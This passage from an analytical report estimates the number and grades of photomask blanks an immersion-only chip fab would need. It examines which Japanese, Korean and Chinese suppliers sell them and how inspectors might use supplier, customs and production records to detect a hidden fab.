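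The gap widens at 5 nm, where Jones estimates 111 masks without EUV and 70 with it. Cadence, a maker of chip design software, inferred similar numbers from a 2019 TSMC talk: more than 100 masks without EUV and about 75 with it.

N+2 resembles the 7 nm process that Jones modelled, since both have a minimum metal pitch of about 40 nm. N+3 probably needs a few more masks because of its tighter M0, but far fewer than 111. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete N+3 mask set and is available to paying subscribers, so a government could use it to replace this estimate with a measured count.

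SMIC's next process could come closer to Jones's 5 nm figure. Ahmad and Wagner expect a successor to N+3 would shrink M2 to about 35 nm, which requires quadruple patterning, and perhaps M1 to 36 nm. Fitting more wires into the same space puts the breaks in them closer together, which would probably require more cut masks.

### Which blanks the set requires

No public source breaks down an immersion fab's mask set by scanner type, but the pitches allow a rough estimate. With the same k1 of 0.28, a dry ArF scanner with an aperture of 0.93 can print pitches down to about 116 nm, and a KrF scanner with the same aperture can print down to about 150 nm. An i-line scanner, which uses 365 nm light from a mercury lamp, can print down to about 315 nm with an aperture of 0.65.

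Above M6, the Kirin 9030 has four metal layers at a 128 nm pitch and one at 148 nm. Dry ArF could print these five layers and the vias between them with about ten masks. The top two layers have pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nm, which i-line can print easily. I-line accounts for about six masks, which cover these two layers, their vias, the openings for the chip's external contacts and one or two deep implant steps.

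Jones's lower count of 28 multipatterned masks, plus six for M4 to M6 and their vias, gives a minimum of about 35 immersion masks, and ASML's count of 54 is the maximum. The remaining masks are for KrF lithography. Many of them define where the fab implants atoms to tune the transistors, and those openings are usually much wider than the wires.

| Scanner | Main layers | Masks out of 83 | Blank |
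|---|---|---|---|
| ArF immersion | fins, gates, contacts, M0–M6 | 35–54 | ArF phase-shift or OMOG, top grade |
| Dry ArF | M7–M11 | about 10 | ArF phase-shift or binary, lower grade |
| KrF | most implants | 13–32 | KrF phase-shift or chromium |
| i-line | M12–M13, deep implants, external contacts | about 6 | chromium |

A blank's product name may not show whether it is for dry or immersion lithography. The water in an immersion scanner never touches the mask, so the same phase-shift film works for both. Immersion blanks differ mainly in having fewer defects, flatter glass and a resist suited to finer patterns. An inspector would need to know a blank's grade as well as its type to tell them apart.

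Immersion masks for contacts, vias and cuts benefit most from a phase-shift film, because small isolated holes have poor contrast. Masks for dense lines can use either a phase-shift film or OMOG, whichever prints better in the fab's simulations.

The masks used to form the finest lines on the chip are among the least demanding. Their core lines have a pitch of 130 nm for M0 and 128 nm for the fins, which even a dry ArF scanner could resolve. A fab short of top-grade blanks could try chromium binary blanks for these two masks, but it would save very few top-grade blanks and risk its yield, because uneven core lines make uneven gaps between the final wires. The cut masks for the same layers would still need the best grade.

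Designers could avoid more immersion masks by loosening the upper wiring. If they widened the pitch of metal layers M4 to M6 from 80 to 128 nm, six masks might no longer need immersion, though the chip would probably have to be larger or slower. KrF phase-shift blanks can't replace ArF ones, because a film that delays 248 nm light by the required 180 degrees would delay 193 nm light by about 230 degrees if its refractive index were the same at both wavelengths.

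### What would stand out in the orders

An immersion-only fab differs most from an EUV fab in the share of its masks that need top-grade ArF blanks. By ASML's count, that share is 54 out of 83, or about 65 percent. If nine EUV masks replaced 35 of the immersion masks, the share would fall to 19 out of 57, or 33 percent. But few EUV fabs at this density replace that many. siliconmatter, in *ASML debunks peak litho narrative*, estimates that TSMC's N6, the closest match to N+3, uses EUV for up to five layers and still has 75 to 80 DUV masks. An order of blanks for an N6 mask set would therefore be much like SMIC's, apart from a few EUV blanks.

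Fabs with EUV also buy many immersion blanks. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC still uses immersion scanners for most patterning steps on its 3 nm chips, and that ASML sold 131 of these scanners in 2025.

Older logic chips need the same grade of blank, but fewer of them per design. A typical 28 nm process has a minimum metal pitch of about 90 nm, which one immersion exposure can print at a k1 of 0.31, nearly as demanding as SMIC's M4 to M6. Memory makers also buy many blanks. According to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Outsources Photomasks for the First Time* (2025), advanced memory chips now take more than 60 masks, up from 30–40, partly because of multipatterning.

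A hidden fab's demand for mask blanks would be small compared with lawful demand. The hypothetical EUV fab described earlier used 64 EUV blanks a year for one new design. On the same assumptions about spares and rejects, an immersion fab with an 83-mask set would use 332 blanks, of which 140 to 216 would be top-grade immersion blanks. Its consumption would be easier to notice than the EUV fab's because it is larger, but the lawful demand that could conceal it is also far larger. If a 28 nm design needs ten immersion masks, a foundry that introduces 100 such designs a year needs 1,000 of them before spares and rejects. According to industry figures in 冠石科技's filing, the number of Chinese fabs that process 300 mm wafers, the size used for advanced chips, will grow from 29 in 2024 to 71 in 2027.

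Those few hundred blanks could support a lot of production. Jones's cost model spreads the price of each mask over as many as 10,000 exposures. If each exposure is one wafer and each wafer holds 60 large processors, a single mask set would produce 600,000 processors, including defective ones. The 10,000 figure is an accounting assumption, and masks may last longer. Design changes would raise the demand for blanks, since correcting the wiring on M0 could require replacing four or five masks where an EUV fab might replace one.

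TechInsights' *Reticles Demand H2 2025 Update* (2026) forecasts worldwide mask shipments by type of scanner, with immersion as a separate category. Inspectors can use this as a baseline for the whole market, but a few hundred blanks would be too few to notice in it, so they would have to look at individual buyers.

SMIC makes its most advanced masks in its own mask shop, so the shop's orders combine blanks for N+3 and for less advanced chips. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, at the government's direction. More than one lawful Chinese buyer may therefore soon have the order pattern of an immersion-only fab.

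A new mask shop that served only a hidden fab would be easier to spot, because about half or more of its blanks would be top-grade ArF and it would have no older products to account for the rest. It could disguise this by buying KrF and chromium blanks it didn't need, which are cheaper and which inspectors would have little reason to track.

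## Hoya, Shin-Etsu and S&S Tech: who sells ArF immersion blanks

Nearly all the ArF blanks used in China come from two Japanese companies, Hoya and Shin-Etsu, according to Sun and Ao. They write that South Korea's S&S Tech can compete with Hoya in China on chromium and KrF phase-shift blanks, but that its ArF phase-shift blanks have only reached processes of about 55 nm. If they are right, the records of Hoya and Shin-Etsu would show an inspector looking for suspicious orders of top-grade ArF blanks almost every ArF blank that Chinese mask shops buy.

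A 55 nm process doesn't need immersion, because its tightest wiring has a pitch of roughly 160 nm and a dry ArF scanner can print pitches down to about 116 nm. If this account is right, S&S Tech had no established immersion-grade business in China in January 2026.

Sun and Ao give no source for either claim. They were also writing for investors in a company that hopes to take business from the Japanese suppliers, so their account needs checking.

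### The two Japanese makers

Hoya publishes separate market-share charts for EUV and DUV blanks in *Information Technology Domain*, part of its 2025 annual report. Hoya estimated the shares itself, by value rather than by number of plates. A company that sells mostly expensive grades has a larger share by value than by count, and an inspector would need the count.

Hoya's DUV blank sales grew steadily in the year to March 2026, which the company attributes to a richer mix of DUV blanks for chips that also use EUV and to more demand from China. It doesn't say how much it sold in China. Envalith's *HOYA Corporation*, a profile on a financial data site, puts the company's revenue for the year at 947.7 billion yen, with 37 percent from the division that makes blanks. That division's revenue of roughly 350 billion yen also includes display masks, glass disks for hard drives and camera lenses,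 so sales of blanks alone were lower.

Hoya also has a plant in Chongqing that makes finished masks for phone and television screens, and ran it at a higher rate during the year to meet demand. The plant presumably needs display blanks, some of which may come from Hoya's own factories abroad. A record of Hoya plates entering China therefore doesn't necessarily involve a chip fab.

Shin-Etsu makes blanks at two plants, both in Japan. According to the company's annual securities report for the year to March 2026, its Naoetsu plant in Niigata began making synthetic quartz plates for photomasks in 1979, photoresist in 1992 and finished mask blanks in 2005. The Takefu plant in Fukui also has blank-making equipment. Indian Chemical News' *Shin-Etsu Chemical to build fourth production base for semiconductor lithography materials* mentions another site in Taiwan, but the securities report lists only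 photoresist equipment there. A new plant in Isesaki will make "semiconductor exposure materials", which could include blanks.

Shin-Etsu doesn't publish its blank revenue either. Its blanks belong to an electronic materials division that had sales of 1,016 billion yen, mostly from much larger businesses such as silicon wafers. In its *Annual Report 2022*, Shin-Etsu ranked itself second in the world in "advanced photomask blanks", based on its own research. It also reports that its EUV blanks have entered volume production, making it the third maker alongside Hoya and AGC.

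Inspectors would need Shin-Etsu's shipping records to identify its buyers, because the group mostly produces to forecast, not to order, and its production records would contain little information about them. Shin-Etsu also sells electronic materials through foreign subsidiaries, including one in Singapore. If blanks pass through such a subsidiary, the factory's records may not identify any later buyer, and inspectors would need the subsidiary's books to find the mask shop.

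### S&S Tech

S&S Tech makes its DUV blanks in Daegu. It had revenue of 243 billion won in 2025, about 70 percent of it from exports, and has just over 30 customers. Komachine, a Korean industrial directory, lists binary, KrF phase-shift and ArF phase-shift blanks among S&S Tech's chip products.

Most of S&S Tech's revenue comes from display blanks. Lee and Kim estimated its 2025 sales at 160.5 billion won for display blanks and 80.5 billion for chip blanks. They also wrote, in a passage on display blanks, that Chinese customers had filled its order book into early 2026. Neither the high export share nor the full order book is evidence that S&S Tech sells many ArF blanks to China.

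S&S Tech's chip blanks seem to be improving. Lee and Kim expected quarterly sales of chip blanks to rise from 16.5 billion won at the start of 2025 to 24.3 billion at the end, although the DUV line was already running at full capacity. They attributed the growth to a better product mix. A shift from chromium to phase-shift blanks would have this effect, but they don't break down sales by grade.

Samsung is the customer most likely to take S&S Tech into immersion grades. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Outsourcing Low-End Photomasks, Focusing Resources on ArF and EUV* (2025) cites a Business Korea report that Samsung was stepping up efforts to replace Japanese ArF blanks with Korean ones. It doesn't name the Korean supplier. But S&S Tech was still Korea's only blank vendor in 2023, according to Kang's *SK Enpulse develops blank mask used in chip production* (2023), and Samsung and a related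 shareholder own 8 percent of it. Samsung uses immersion scanners for its advanced memory chips, so replacing a large part of its Japanese ArF blanks would take S&S Tech well past 55 nm.

S&S Tech's position could be much stronger in Korea than in China. Each customer tests blanks on its own equipment, so Samsung's approval would not qualify the same blank at SMIC. The approval would still show that S&S Tech can make blanks of that grade, and a Chinese buyer cut off from Japanese suppliers would have good reason to start testing them.

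### How well the claim about China holds up

The closest thing to a second source is CFi.CN's *空白掩膜版国产替代加速* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from September. It puts the Chinese-made share of ArF blanks at almost zero and the Japanese share of the world market at 83 percent. The sentence with the 83 percent figure begins with ArF blanks, but the figure may also cover other grades. The item draws on brokers' reports, so it may be based on the same industry gossip as Sun and Ao's note.

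S&S Tech's revenue allows a rough independent check. Sun and Ao estimate how much China spends on chip blanks by starting with a Chinese market for chip masks of 18.7 billion yuan in 2025. They assume that production costs are 40 to 50 percent of mask sales, that materials are 50 to 60 percent of those costs, and that blanks are 90 percent of the materials:

18.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 3.4 billion yuan at the low end, and

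18.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 5.0 billion yuan at the high end.

S&S Tech's 80.5 billion won is about 0.41 billion yuan at the exchange rate in the same note. Even if the company had sold all its chip blanks to China, it would have supplied only 8 to 12 percent of the market. Its actual share must be lower, since it also sells to customers in Korea and elsewhere.

This check covers all grades together. S&S Tech could have a larger share of ArF blanks if it sold little else in China, but Sun and Ao say its strength in China is in chromium and KrF blanks. One known exception to the Japanese duopoly is the former SK Enpulse business, which sells ArF and KrF blanks to Chinese mask shops. Its 2024 revenue was only 4.3 million yuan, about 0.1% of the Chinese market.

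Hoya and Shin-Etsu therefore probably supply nearly all of China's ArF blanks, at least for immersion grades, though nobody has published a reliable percentage. The 55 nm limit on S&S Tech is less certain, because it describes what Chinese customers had accepted by the start of 2026. A single successful qualification at a smaller node would make it out of date.

### Longer lists of suppliers

Market-research reports make the field look more crowded than it is. MarketPublishers' *Global Blank Mask (Photomask Substrates) Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* profiles AGC, ULVAC Coating and Telic alongside Hoya, Shin-Etsu and S&S Tech. But it covers blanks for chips, flat screens and printed circuit boards, made of cheap soda glass as well as quartz, and an immersion fab could not use most of them.

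Sun and Ao rank AGC among the top blank makers worldwide but don't list it among China's ArF blank suppliers. AGC is known for its EUV blanks. ULVAC Coating, also Japanese, mainly sells chromium blanks and older phase-shift grades. It has some of the necessary know-how because it has developed an ArF phase-shift film, but producing a nearly defect-free plate that a customer approves takes much more than a working film. Telic is a small American firm known for chromium-coated plates.

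| Grade | Known suppliers |
|---|---|
| Chromium | Hoya, S&S Tech, ULVAC Coating, Telic; Chinese makers in customer trials |
| KrF phase-shift | Hoya, S&S Tech, ULVAC Coating, the former SK Enpulse business |
| ArF for dry scanners | Hoya, Shin-Etsu, S&S Tech, the former SK Enpulse business |
| ArF for immersion scanners | Hoya, Shin-Etsu; perhaps S&S Tech and the former SK Enpulse business |
| EUV | Hoya, AGC, Shin-Etsu; S&S Tech in final evaluation at Samsung |

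Fewer companies supply the higher grades, which is what an inspector would want. But the table shows the market only as it is now. AGC already produces EUV blanks, which are harder to make, and could probably enter the ArF market if a shortage made it worthwhile. The Chinese makers are starting with chromium blanks, and Sun and Ao describe these companies' work on ArF phase-shift and OMOG blanks as still at an early stage.

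Market totals are even less useful than the lists. Global Info Research's *Global Photomask Blank Market 2026 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application* puts the 2025 market at 3.3 billion dollars and 306,500 square metres. A 6-inch plate covers 0.0232 square metres, so if all that area were chip blanks, there would be about 13 million of them, enough for 159,000 of the 83-mask sets described earlier. Large display plates must make up most of the area. A common size for television panels, 1,220 by 1,400 mm, has the area of more than 70 chip blanks.

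Product names also don't reliably distinguish chip blanks from display blanks. *에스앤에스텍, '삼성D향' 고해상도 OLED용 DUV 위상반전 블랭크마스크 국책과제 돌입* (이, 2026) describes a state-backed project in which S&S Tech is developing a DUV phase-shift blank for Samsung Display. A search of sales records for "DUV" and "phase-shift" would include these display blanks. Plate size is a safer filter, since chip scanners take only the 6-inch format.

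Some sources also confuse blanks with finished masks. Sun and Ao title a chart of Hoya's share "photomasks", though Hoya's strength is in blanks. Another of their charts gives Hoya 2 percent of the world market for finished chip masks. A reader who mistook that figure for Hoya's share of blanks would overlook the most important supplier.

### What a supplier knows about its customer

A blank maker can tell whether a blank is immersion-grade from the film, defect limit and flatness the customer ordered. A supplier of resist-coated blanks can also infer something about the customer's equipment and patterns from the resist. For example, a thin electron-beam resist on an ArF phase-shift blank is meant for fine features.

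The type of resist on a blank can indicate which layer the mask is for. Positive resist, which washes away where the electron beam exposes it, suits masks for contacts and vias, where only small holes let light through. Negative resist suits mostly clear masks with thin opaque lines. A fab without EUV needs about 15 masks for its contacts and lowest vias alone, so its mask shop would probably order many blanks with positive resist. An order for blanks without resist suggests the buyer can coat its own, and perhaps that it plans to store them.

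The supplier learns still more during qualification. Kang notes that customers take a long time to verify a blank and then tend to stay with their supplier. In 金融界's *聚和材料：空白掩膜版产品已通过SK海力士等国内外半导体客户的量产验证 并实现量产销售* (2026), the new owner of the SK Enpulse business expects Chinese customers to spend at least six months checking the quality and consistency of its blanks. During this time, the supplier ships samples, answers complaints and adjusts the film or resist to the customer's tools. A new mask shop that asked for immersion-grade samples would therefore attract the supplier's attention months before it placed a large order.

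A hidden shop could avoid much of this by copying a declared one. If it used the same electron-beam writer, etching machines and recipes, it could order blanks that the declared shop had already approved. The declared shop could also pass on some of its own plates.

The circuit data goes only to the mask shop, so the supplier doesn't know what the shop writes on the plate, which chip the mask is for or which fab will use it. The supplier also doesn't know how many blanks the shop has spoiled.

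A blank's delivery address can also be misleading. According to Envalith, the merchant mask maker Tekscend runs its eight plants as a single "virtual" plant to keep them all busy, so a blank delivered in one country may become a mask for a customer in another. TrendForce says Chinese chip designers without their own fabs are driving up demand for masks from South Korea. The blank maker's records for those masks show a Korean address, although the designer is in China and the fab could be in any country.

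Samsung's case shows how such records can shift without any change in chip production. Samsung long made all its own masks, but in September 2025 TrendForce reported that Samsung had ordered i-line and KrF masks for memory chips from PKL, Photronics' Korean subsidiary. PKL now has to buy the blanks for those masks. An inspector who followed only the blank makers' sales would see Samsung's orders fall and PKL's rise, and might wonder what PKL's new customer was making. Samsung kept its ArF and EUV mask production in-house, so the change did not affect the grades that matter most for detection.

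The timing of orders is also a poor guide to a fab's output. Kang reported in 2023 that demand for blanks was rising despite a slump in the chip market, because design companies were using the slump to develop new products. A surge in orders for ArF blanks could therefore result from more chip design work as easily as from a new fab.

### What customs records add

Customs records might fill some of these gaps, particularly if a supplier refused to cooperate. Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of six-digit codes. Heading 3701 covers unexposed plates with a light-sensitive coating, which includes blanks with resist. Plates with any side longer than 255 mm belong under 3701.30, and smaller ones that aren't for X-rays, instant prints or colour photography belong under 3701.99. The codes can therefore separate a 152 mm chip blank from a large display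 blank, which the market reports often fail to do.

The six-digit trade codes don't distinguish ArF blanks from chromium ones, because they take no account of film, wavelength or defect limits. Code 3701.99 also covers ordinary photographic plates. A blank without resist has no sensitive coating, so it would probably come under one of the headings for glass, along with many unrelated goods. The heading for unexposed plates doesn't cover finished masks, so a state that imported masks instead of blanks wouldn't appear in these figures.

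Customs forms also record value and weight, from which an analyst can make a rough guess at the grade. A 6-inch quartz plate weighs about 325 grams, so the analyst can estimate the number of plates from a shipment's weight, then divide the value by that number to get an average price. ArF blanks cost far more than chromium ones, but a shipment that mixes grades hides the difference. If a chromium blank cost 200 dollars and an ArF blank 2,000, a shipment of 90 chromium and ten ArF blanks would average 380 dollars a plate, and an analyst could mistake it for 100 blanks of a middling grade.

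Published trade statistics are coarser still, since they add up all shipments between two countries over a month or a year. The hypothetical immersion fab described earlier would use 332 blanks a year, weighing about 108 kg in total. Nobody would notice that amount in the trade between Japan and China. Customs declarations for individual shipments would be more useful because they name the sender and recipient, but governments usually keep them confidential.

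Japan and South Korea could improve on this by adding digits to the international code, as countries often do, to give ArF blanks their own category. Export licences would provide more detail, since an applicant normally has to name the end user. But if the rules became strict enough to stop sales to China, they would also end the record of Chinese buyers and give Chinese mask shops a strong reason to switch to a supplier that inspectors could not reach.

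## SK Enpulse's blank business: a new supplier and its sale to a Chinese owner

The South Korean company SK Enpulse and its parent took about five years from starting an ArF blank business to making their first sales. A Chinese company then bought the business in less than seven months. It is now building a second plant in Shanghai, where foreign inspectors could not demand sales records without China's consent.

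### Five years to a first sale

SK Enpulse's parent SKC, a materials company in the same group as the memory maker SK Hynix, started the blank business in 2018. Two Japanese companies then held over 99 percent of the market for high-end blanks, according to Hwang's *SKC Accelerates High-End Domestic Production of Semiconductor Process Core Material 'Blank Mask'*. SKC skipped the easier chromium grades and aimed for phase-shift blanks. It built a plant in Cheonan, south of Seoul, between April and December 2019 for about 43 billion won (roughly 220 million yuan or 31 million dollars at the exchange rates of the later sale).

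By March 2020, the plant was making prototypes for customers to test, and SKC hoped to start selling that year, but sales didn't begin until 2023. Noh (2024), in *SK Hynix to procure blank masks from own affiliate*, attributes the delay to the pandemic and to development time. Kang dates the blank's successful development to 2022, so the 2020 prototypes were probably not good enough to sell.

The first known buyer was SK Enpulse's sister company SK Hynix, which had until then bought most of its blanks from foreign companies. A sister company has more reason than an outsider to be patient with a new supplier, so an independent newcomer might have waited even longer for a buyer.

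Sales remained very small in 2024, when the business had revenue of 4.3 million yuan, or about 600,000 dollars, and an operating loss of 5.1 million yuan. At 2,000 dollars each, the price assumed earlier for an ArF blank, that revenue equals about 300 blanks. The hypothetical hidden immersion fab would use 332 blanks of all grades a year, so even this minor commercial supplier was already selling about as many blanks as such a fab would need.

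The real loss was probably larger. Sun and Ao give a loss of 4.6 million yuan before depreciation, which leaves only about 0.5 million for depreciation on the plant and equipment. Depreciating the Cheonan plant alone over ten years would take 22 million yuan a year. The accounts may have treated much of the plant as still under construction. The business had assets of 256 million yuan at the end of 2024, more than the plant originally cost, so the group had probably kept investing in it.

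### The sale to Fusion New Material

The buyer, Fusion New Material (聚和材料) of Changzhou, makes the silver paste that carries current out of solar cells. Its board approved the purchase on 9 September 2025, according to its *2025 年年度股东会会议资料* (2026). The price was 68 billion won, or 49 million dollars, with an investment firm as a minority partner, according to Tang's *China’s Fusion New Material Gains on Plan to Buy Chip Raw Material* (2025). The deal included the land, buildings, equipment, stock, patents and staff. Sun and Ao describe the deal as partly a response to China's policy of technological self-reliance.

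In January 2026, approvals from Chinese and foreign authorities were still listed as a risk to the sale, but no authority stopped it. By 31 March, Fusion New Material had bought all of Lumina Mask, the company that now holds the blank business, for 298 million yuan. GMT8 Press' *Aggregate Materials* (2026) notes that this was less than the agreed price and that the transfer of 29 US patent applications was still under way.

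Fusion New Material paid little more than the fair value of the assets it acquired. Yao (2026), in *主业盈利超预期，国产空白掩模版龙头未来可期*, a note from the broker Guojin Securities, puts the goodwill at 12.13 million yuan. Goodwill is the part of the purchase price above that fair value, and here it was 4 percent of the price. The price equaled about 2 percent of the company's 2025 revenue.

Cost is therefore a weak barrier to entering this market, at least for a state, because SKC's spending on the plant would be a minor item in a national chip programme. Time is a stronger barrier, since SKC had a finished plant for more than three years before it sold anything. Fusion New Material skipped most of that wait by buying the business.

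The Cheonan plant is still in South Korea after the change of owner, so if South Korea joined an agreement, its government could order Lumina Mask to show its records. But Lumina Mask now belongs to a company in Wuxi, of which Fusion New Material holds 96.88 percent. If Lumina Mask sold its blanks to a Chinese company in the same group, the Korean records would list that company, not the mask shop that finally received them.

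### Which customers have approved the blanks

In June 2026, Fusion New Material named four customers that had approved its blanks for volume production: SK Hynix, TMC, 迪思微 and 中微掩模. TMC is presumably Taiwan Mask Corporation, and the last two are merchant mask shops in Wuxi. Sun and Ao add a fifth, 新锐光, another Chinese merchant mask shop. 金融界 reported that the company gave its list in answer to a question on an investor platform. The company promises in its shareholder papers to keep such answers factual.

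The company did not specify which grade each customer had approved. It sells phase-shift blanks for both KrF and ArF, so some of these approvals may cover only KrF. Sun and Ao reproduce a product chart from SK Enpulse's website that includes immersion among the company's offerings, but the chart does not show whether any customer has approved it.

SMIC, the most important customer, is missing from both lists. Noh reported in February 2024 that SMIC was testing the blanks. More than two years later, Fusion New Material described its contacts with several Chinese fabs as technical exchanges, which suggests that the fabs had not yet approved anything. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both lists are incomplete and SMIC, which is under US sanctions, may not want suppliers to name it.

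Brokers make broader claims. 中财网's *聚和材料银价扰动消退 Q3扭亏 半导体掩膜版加速放量* (2026), a summary of a broker's note on the news site also known as CFi.CN, says the business covers processes from 14 to 90 nm. But another 中财网 summary, dated 10 November, says customers were still testing samples of the 28 nm ArF blanks, with 45 nm, 55 nm and KrF versions following in parallel and no large sales yet. "Covering" 14 nm therefore probably refers to what the company thinks it can make. A third 中财网 summary, published on 30 October, forecasts approvals between the end of 2026 and 2027.

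The 28 nm samples matter most because a 28 nm chip's tightest wiring needs immersion, as SMIC's M4 to M6 layers do. If customers approve these blanks, a Chinese-owned company will have passed the 55 nm level S&S Tech had reached in China. SMIC could probably use such blanks for part of the N+3 mask set, although the contact and cut masks may need a better grade.

### The Shanghai plant

Fusion New Material plans to switch Chinese customers to blanks from a plant in China once they have approved the ones from Cheonan. Its reason is the size of the home market. In a summary of its annual report, 聚和材料 (2026) cites a consultancy's forecast that Chinese demand for blanks will grow from 2.9 billion yuan in 2024 to 7.6 billion in 2029. The company adds that very few firms can produce blanks in volume.

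Yao gives the planned capacity as 40,000 plates a year in two phases, which the company wants to fund by selling shares in Hong Kong. By May, it had ordered the equipment for the first phase (曾, 郭 and 徐, 2026, *2026年一季报点评*). Construction of the new line had begun by late November, according to 中财网's *聚和材料Q3扭亏 静待半导体掩膜版放量* (2026), another summary of a broker's note. On 2 December, 第一财经's *聚和材料：发行境外上市股份（H股）获得中国证监会备案* (2026) reported that China's securities regulator had registered the share sale. Hong Kong's regulator and stock exchange still have to approve it.

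The company can probably finish the first phase without the new shares, but the second phase is less certain. Its net profit fell 95 percent to 12.4 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because of swings in the silver price, but it still had about 1.5 billion yuan in cash. That is more than enough if the first phase costs roughly what SKC spent in Cheonan.

Brokers disagree on when the Shanghai line will produce its first 20,000 plates a year. 中财网's *聚和材料Q3盈利扭亏 银包铜突破+掩膜版放量在即* (2026) reports a forecast of full output in the first half of 2027, while the summaries of 30 October and 30 November forecast that output will only start to rise in the second half. The later date is more plausible because work on the line has just begun. Customers will probably also want to test the Shanghai blanks separately, since different machines leave different defects. Large supplies of immersion-grade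 blanks from Shanghai therefore look unlikely before 2028, and could be delayed until 2030 or later if the start-up goes as badly as it did in Cheonan.

The same forecast of full output in early 2027 comes with a long-term target of more than half the market, but the planned capacity is too small for that. At 2,000 dollars a plate, 40,000 plates would bring in about 570 million yuan, or 7 to 8 percent of the demand forecast for 2029. To reach half the market with that many plates, the company would have to charge 95,000 yuan each, close to the price of an EUV blank. The target might refer to a single grade or assume further plants.

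A smaller market share would be enough to worry an inspector, because the hypothetical fab's 332 blanks are less than 2 percent of the first phase's annual capacity.

### China's home-grown makers

The state-controlled company Hunan Omnisun (普照材料) is following a slower route, starting from display blanks. In July 2026, it produced China's first blank for generation 8.5 display factories, a plate of 1.2 by 1.4 metres. *“隐形底片”突围，长沙攻克万亿产业关键材料* (Xu and Liu, 2026) describes how the company's engineers spent nine months on the grinding step alone. The quartz arrives with height differences of several hundred micrometres, which they have to reduce to less than ten.

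Omnisun's experience with grinding and coating will help it make chip blanks, but display blanks have much looser defect requirements. The finest lines on a display mask are about a micrometre wide or more, so a 60 nm pinhole does no harm.

Omnisun is investing 1.84 billion yuan in a site in Changsha for both kinds of blank. It finished the roof of the building for chip blanks in August and plans to start production there in the second half of 2027. It calls the chip blanks high-end but gives no wavelength and names no customer, so there is no evidence yet that they will suit immersion. Omnisun and another Changsha company, probably the chromium plate maker Shaoguang, already supply 70 percent of China's soda-glass blanks between them. Those blanks don't work in immersion scanners because soda glass absorbs 193 nm light.

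Sun and Ao don't say who makes the Chinese chromium chip blanks in customer trials. Shanghai Chuanxin Semiconductor, which develops blanks for chips, is a likely candidate.

| Maker | Chip blanks | Evidence of approval | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumina Mask, Cheonan | KrF and ArF phase-shift | SK Hynix and several mask shops, grades unspecified | small sales; 28 nm ArF samples with customers |
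| Fusion New Material, Shanghai | KrF and ArF, planned | none | construction under way |
| Hunan Omnisun, Changsha | "high-end", grade unspecified | none | building roofed; production planned for late 2027 |
| Other Chinese makers | chromium; ArF phase-shift and OMOG at an early stage | trials of chromium blanks | no known volume supply of ArF blanks |

Two Chinese plants could therefore start making chip blanks within months of each other. Fusion New Material is more likely to succeed with ArF blanks because its engineers can copy a process that already works.

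### The inputs they still have to buy

A Chinese blank maker still needs synthetic quartz plates, resist, and machines to deposit the films and find defects. Foreign companies, most of them Japanese, lead the market for the best grades of nearly all of these. If the new plants depend on these companies, inspectors could ask who supplies the blank makers.

Quartz is the most useful input to count, because each blank uses exactly one quartz plate. Besides Shin-Etsu, a few other Japanese, American and German companies make photomask quartz, and Chinese glassmakers are working on it too. None of the Chinese blank makers has published where its quartz comes from.

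Inspection machines may be harder to replace. A plant that can't find 60 nm defects can't sort good plates from bad ones or identify which step in its process causes the defects. Lasertec is the best-known supplier of these machines. It could tell inspectors how many machines a Chinese plant has, but not how many blanks the plant makes or where they go.

Deposition is less of a bottleneck for ArF blanks than for EUV blanks. An ArF blank has only a few films, compared with the 80 or more layers of an EUV mirror. Several companies make suitable sputtering machines, which knock atoms off a target and onto the plate. 曾 and colleagues don't name the suppliers of the Shanghai equipment.

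Resist has a short shelf life, so a blank maker has to keep buying it. Fusion New Material may be planning to make its own resist. 曾 and colleagues report that it set up another Shanghai company in February 2026 to develop lithography materials alongside the blanks, but they don't specify which materials.

### What a supplier in China does to detection

Once a Chinese plant sells immersion-grade blanks, the Chinese government can, if it wants to hide a fab, tell the plant to leave some deliveries out of its books, and no foreign company will have records that contradict those books. Japanese and South Korean sales records would still cover most Chinese purchases for years, but they would no longer include the hidden fab's.

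Inspectors could try to close this gap with a material balance at the Chinese plant, if China let them in. Suppose foreign suppliers report that they sold the plant 40,000 quartz plates in a year, and the plant declares 20,000 good blanks, a yield of 50 percent. A new plant's yield varies as engineers adjust the process. If inspectors can only narrow the yield to between 45 and 55 percent, the true output could be anything from 18,000 to 22,000 blanks. The plant could then have made up to 2,000 undeclared blanks, enough to supply the hypothetical fab for six years.

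Low yield thus hurts the plant commercially but helps the evader in one way. Inspectors would need to count the rejected plates and also test for themselves whether each one was really bad.

Low yield would not deprive a hidden fab of blanks either. Makers sort finished blanks by defect count, so even a poor process produces some good plates. If only one plate in ten met the top grade, the plant would have to make 2,160 plates, or 11 percent of the first phase's capacity, to get 216 immersion blanks, the most the hypothetical fab would need in a year. Such blanks would be far too expensive for a commercial buyer, but a state might accept the price.

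Sales records would also leave out trial output. The Cheonan plant made prototypes and samples for about three years before it recorded any sales. A Chinese plant in the same position could pass its best trial plates to a hidden mask shop. The shop would have to accept more defects, but it could repair some of them because the films of an ArF blank are on the surface. Inspectors would therefore need production and shipping records from the first day of trial output.

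The signal still works for now because no plant in China is known to make immersion-grade blanks in volume. A hidden Chinese fab that opened in 2027 would probably still depend on blanks from Japan or South Korea, or on a stockpile of them. That could change quickly from about 2028. At full output, the first phase in Shanghai could make 3,320 blanks, ten years' supply for the hypothetical fab, in about two months.

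The Cheonan plant's records will still be somewhat useful after that. Chinese customers are testing Korean blanks before they switch to Chinese ones, so Lumina Mask's shipping records from 2026 and 2027 should identify many of the mask shops that the Shanghai plant will later supply. South Korea could order the company to preserve those records before the customers switch.

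## Mitsui Chemicals, Shin-Etsu and the other makers of ArF pellicles

A Chinese mask shop that switches to Chinese blanks will still need pellicles, and the known makers of ArF pellicles are in Japan, South Korea and the United States. These makers' sales records could therefore remain useful after China starts making its own immersion-grade blanks. But pellicles are cheaper than blanks and probably easier to make, and a determined fab can do without them.

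### How the film works

An ArF pellicle is a thin sheet of fluoropolymer, a plastic related to Teflon, stretched across an aluminium frame. SPIE's *Explanation of pellicles*, an excerpt from a lithography textbook, gives frame heights of 5 to 10 mm, most often 6.35 mm. The mask's glass is also 6.35 mm thick, so particles on the back of the mask are as far out of focus as particles on the pellicle.

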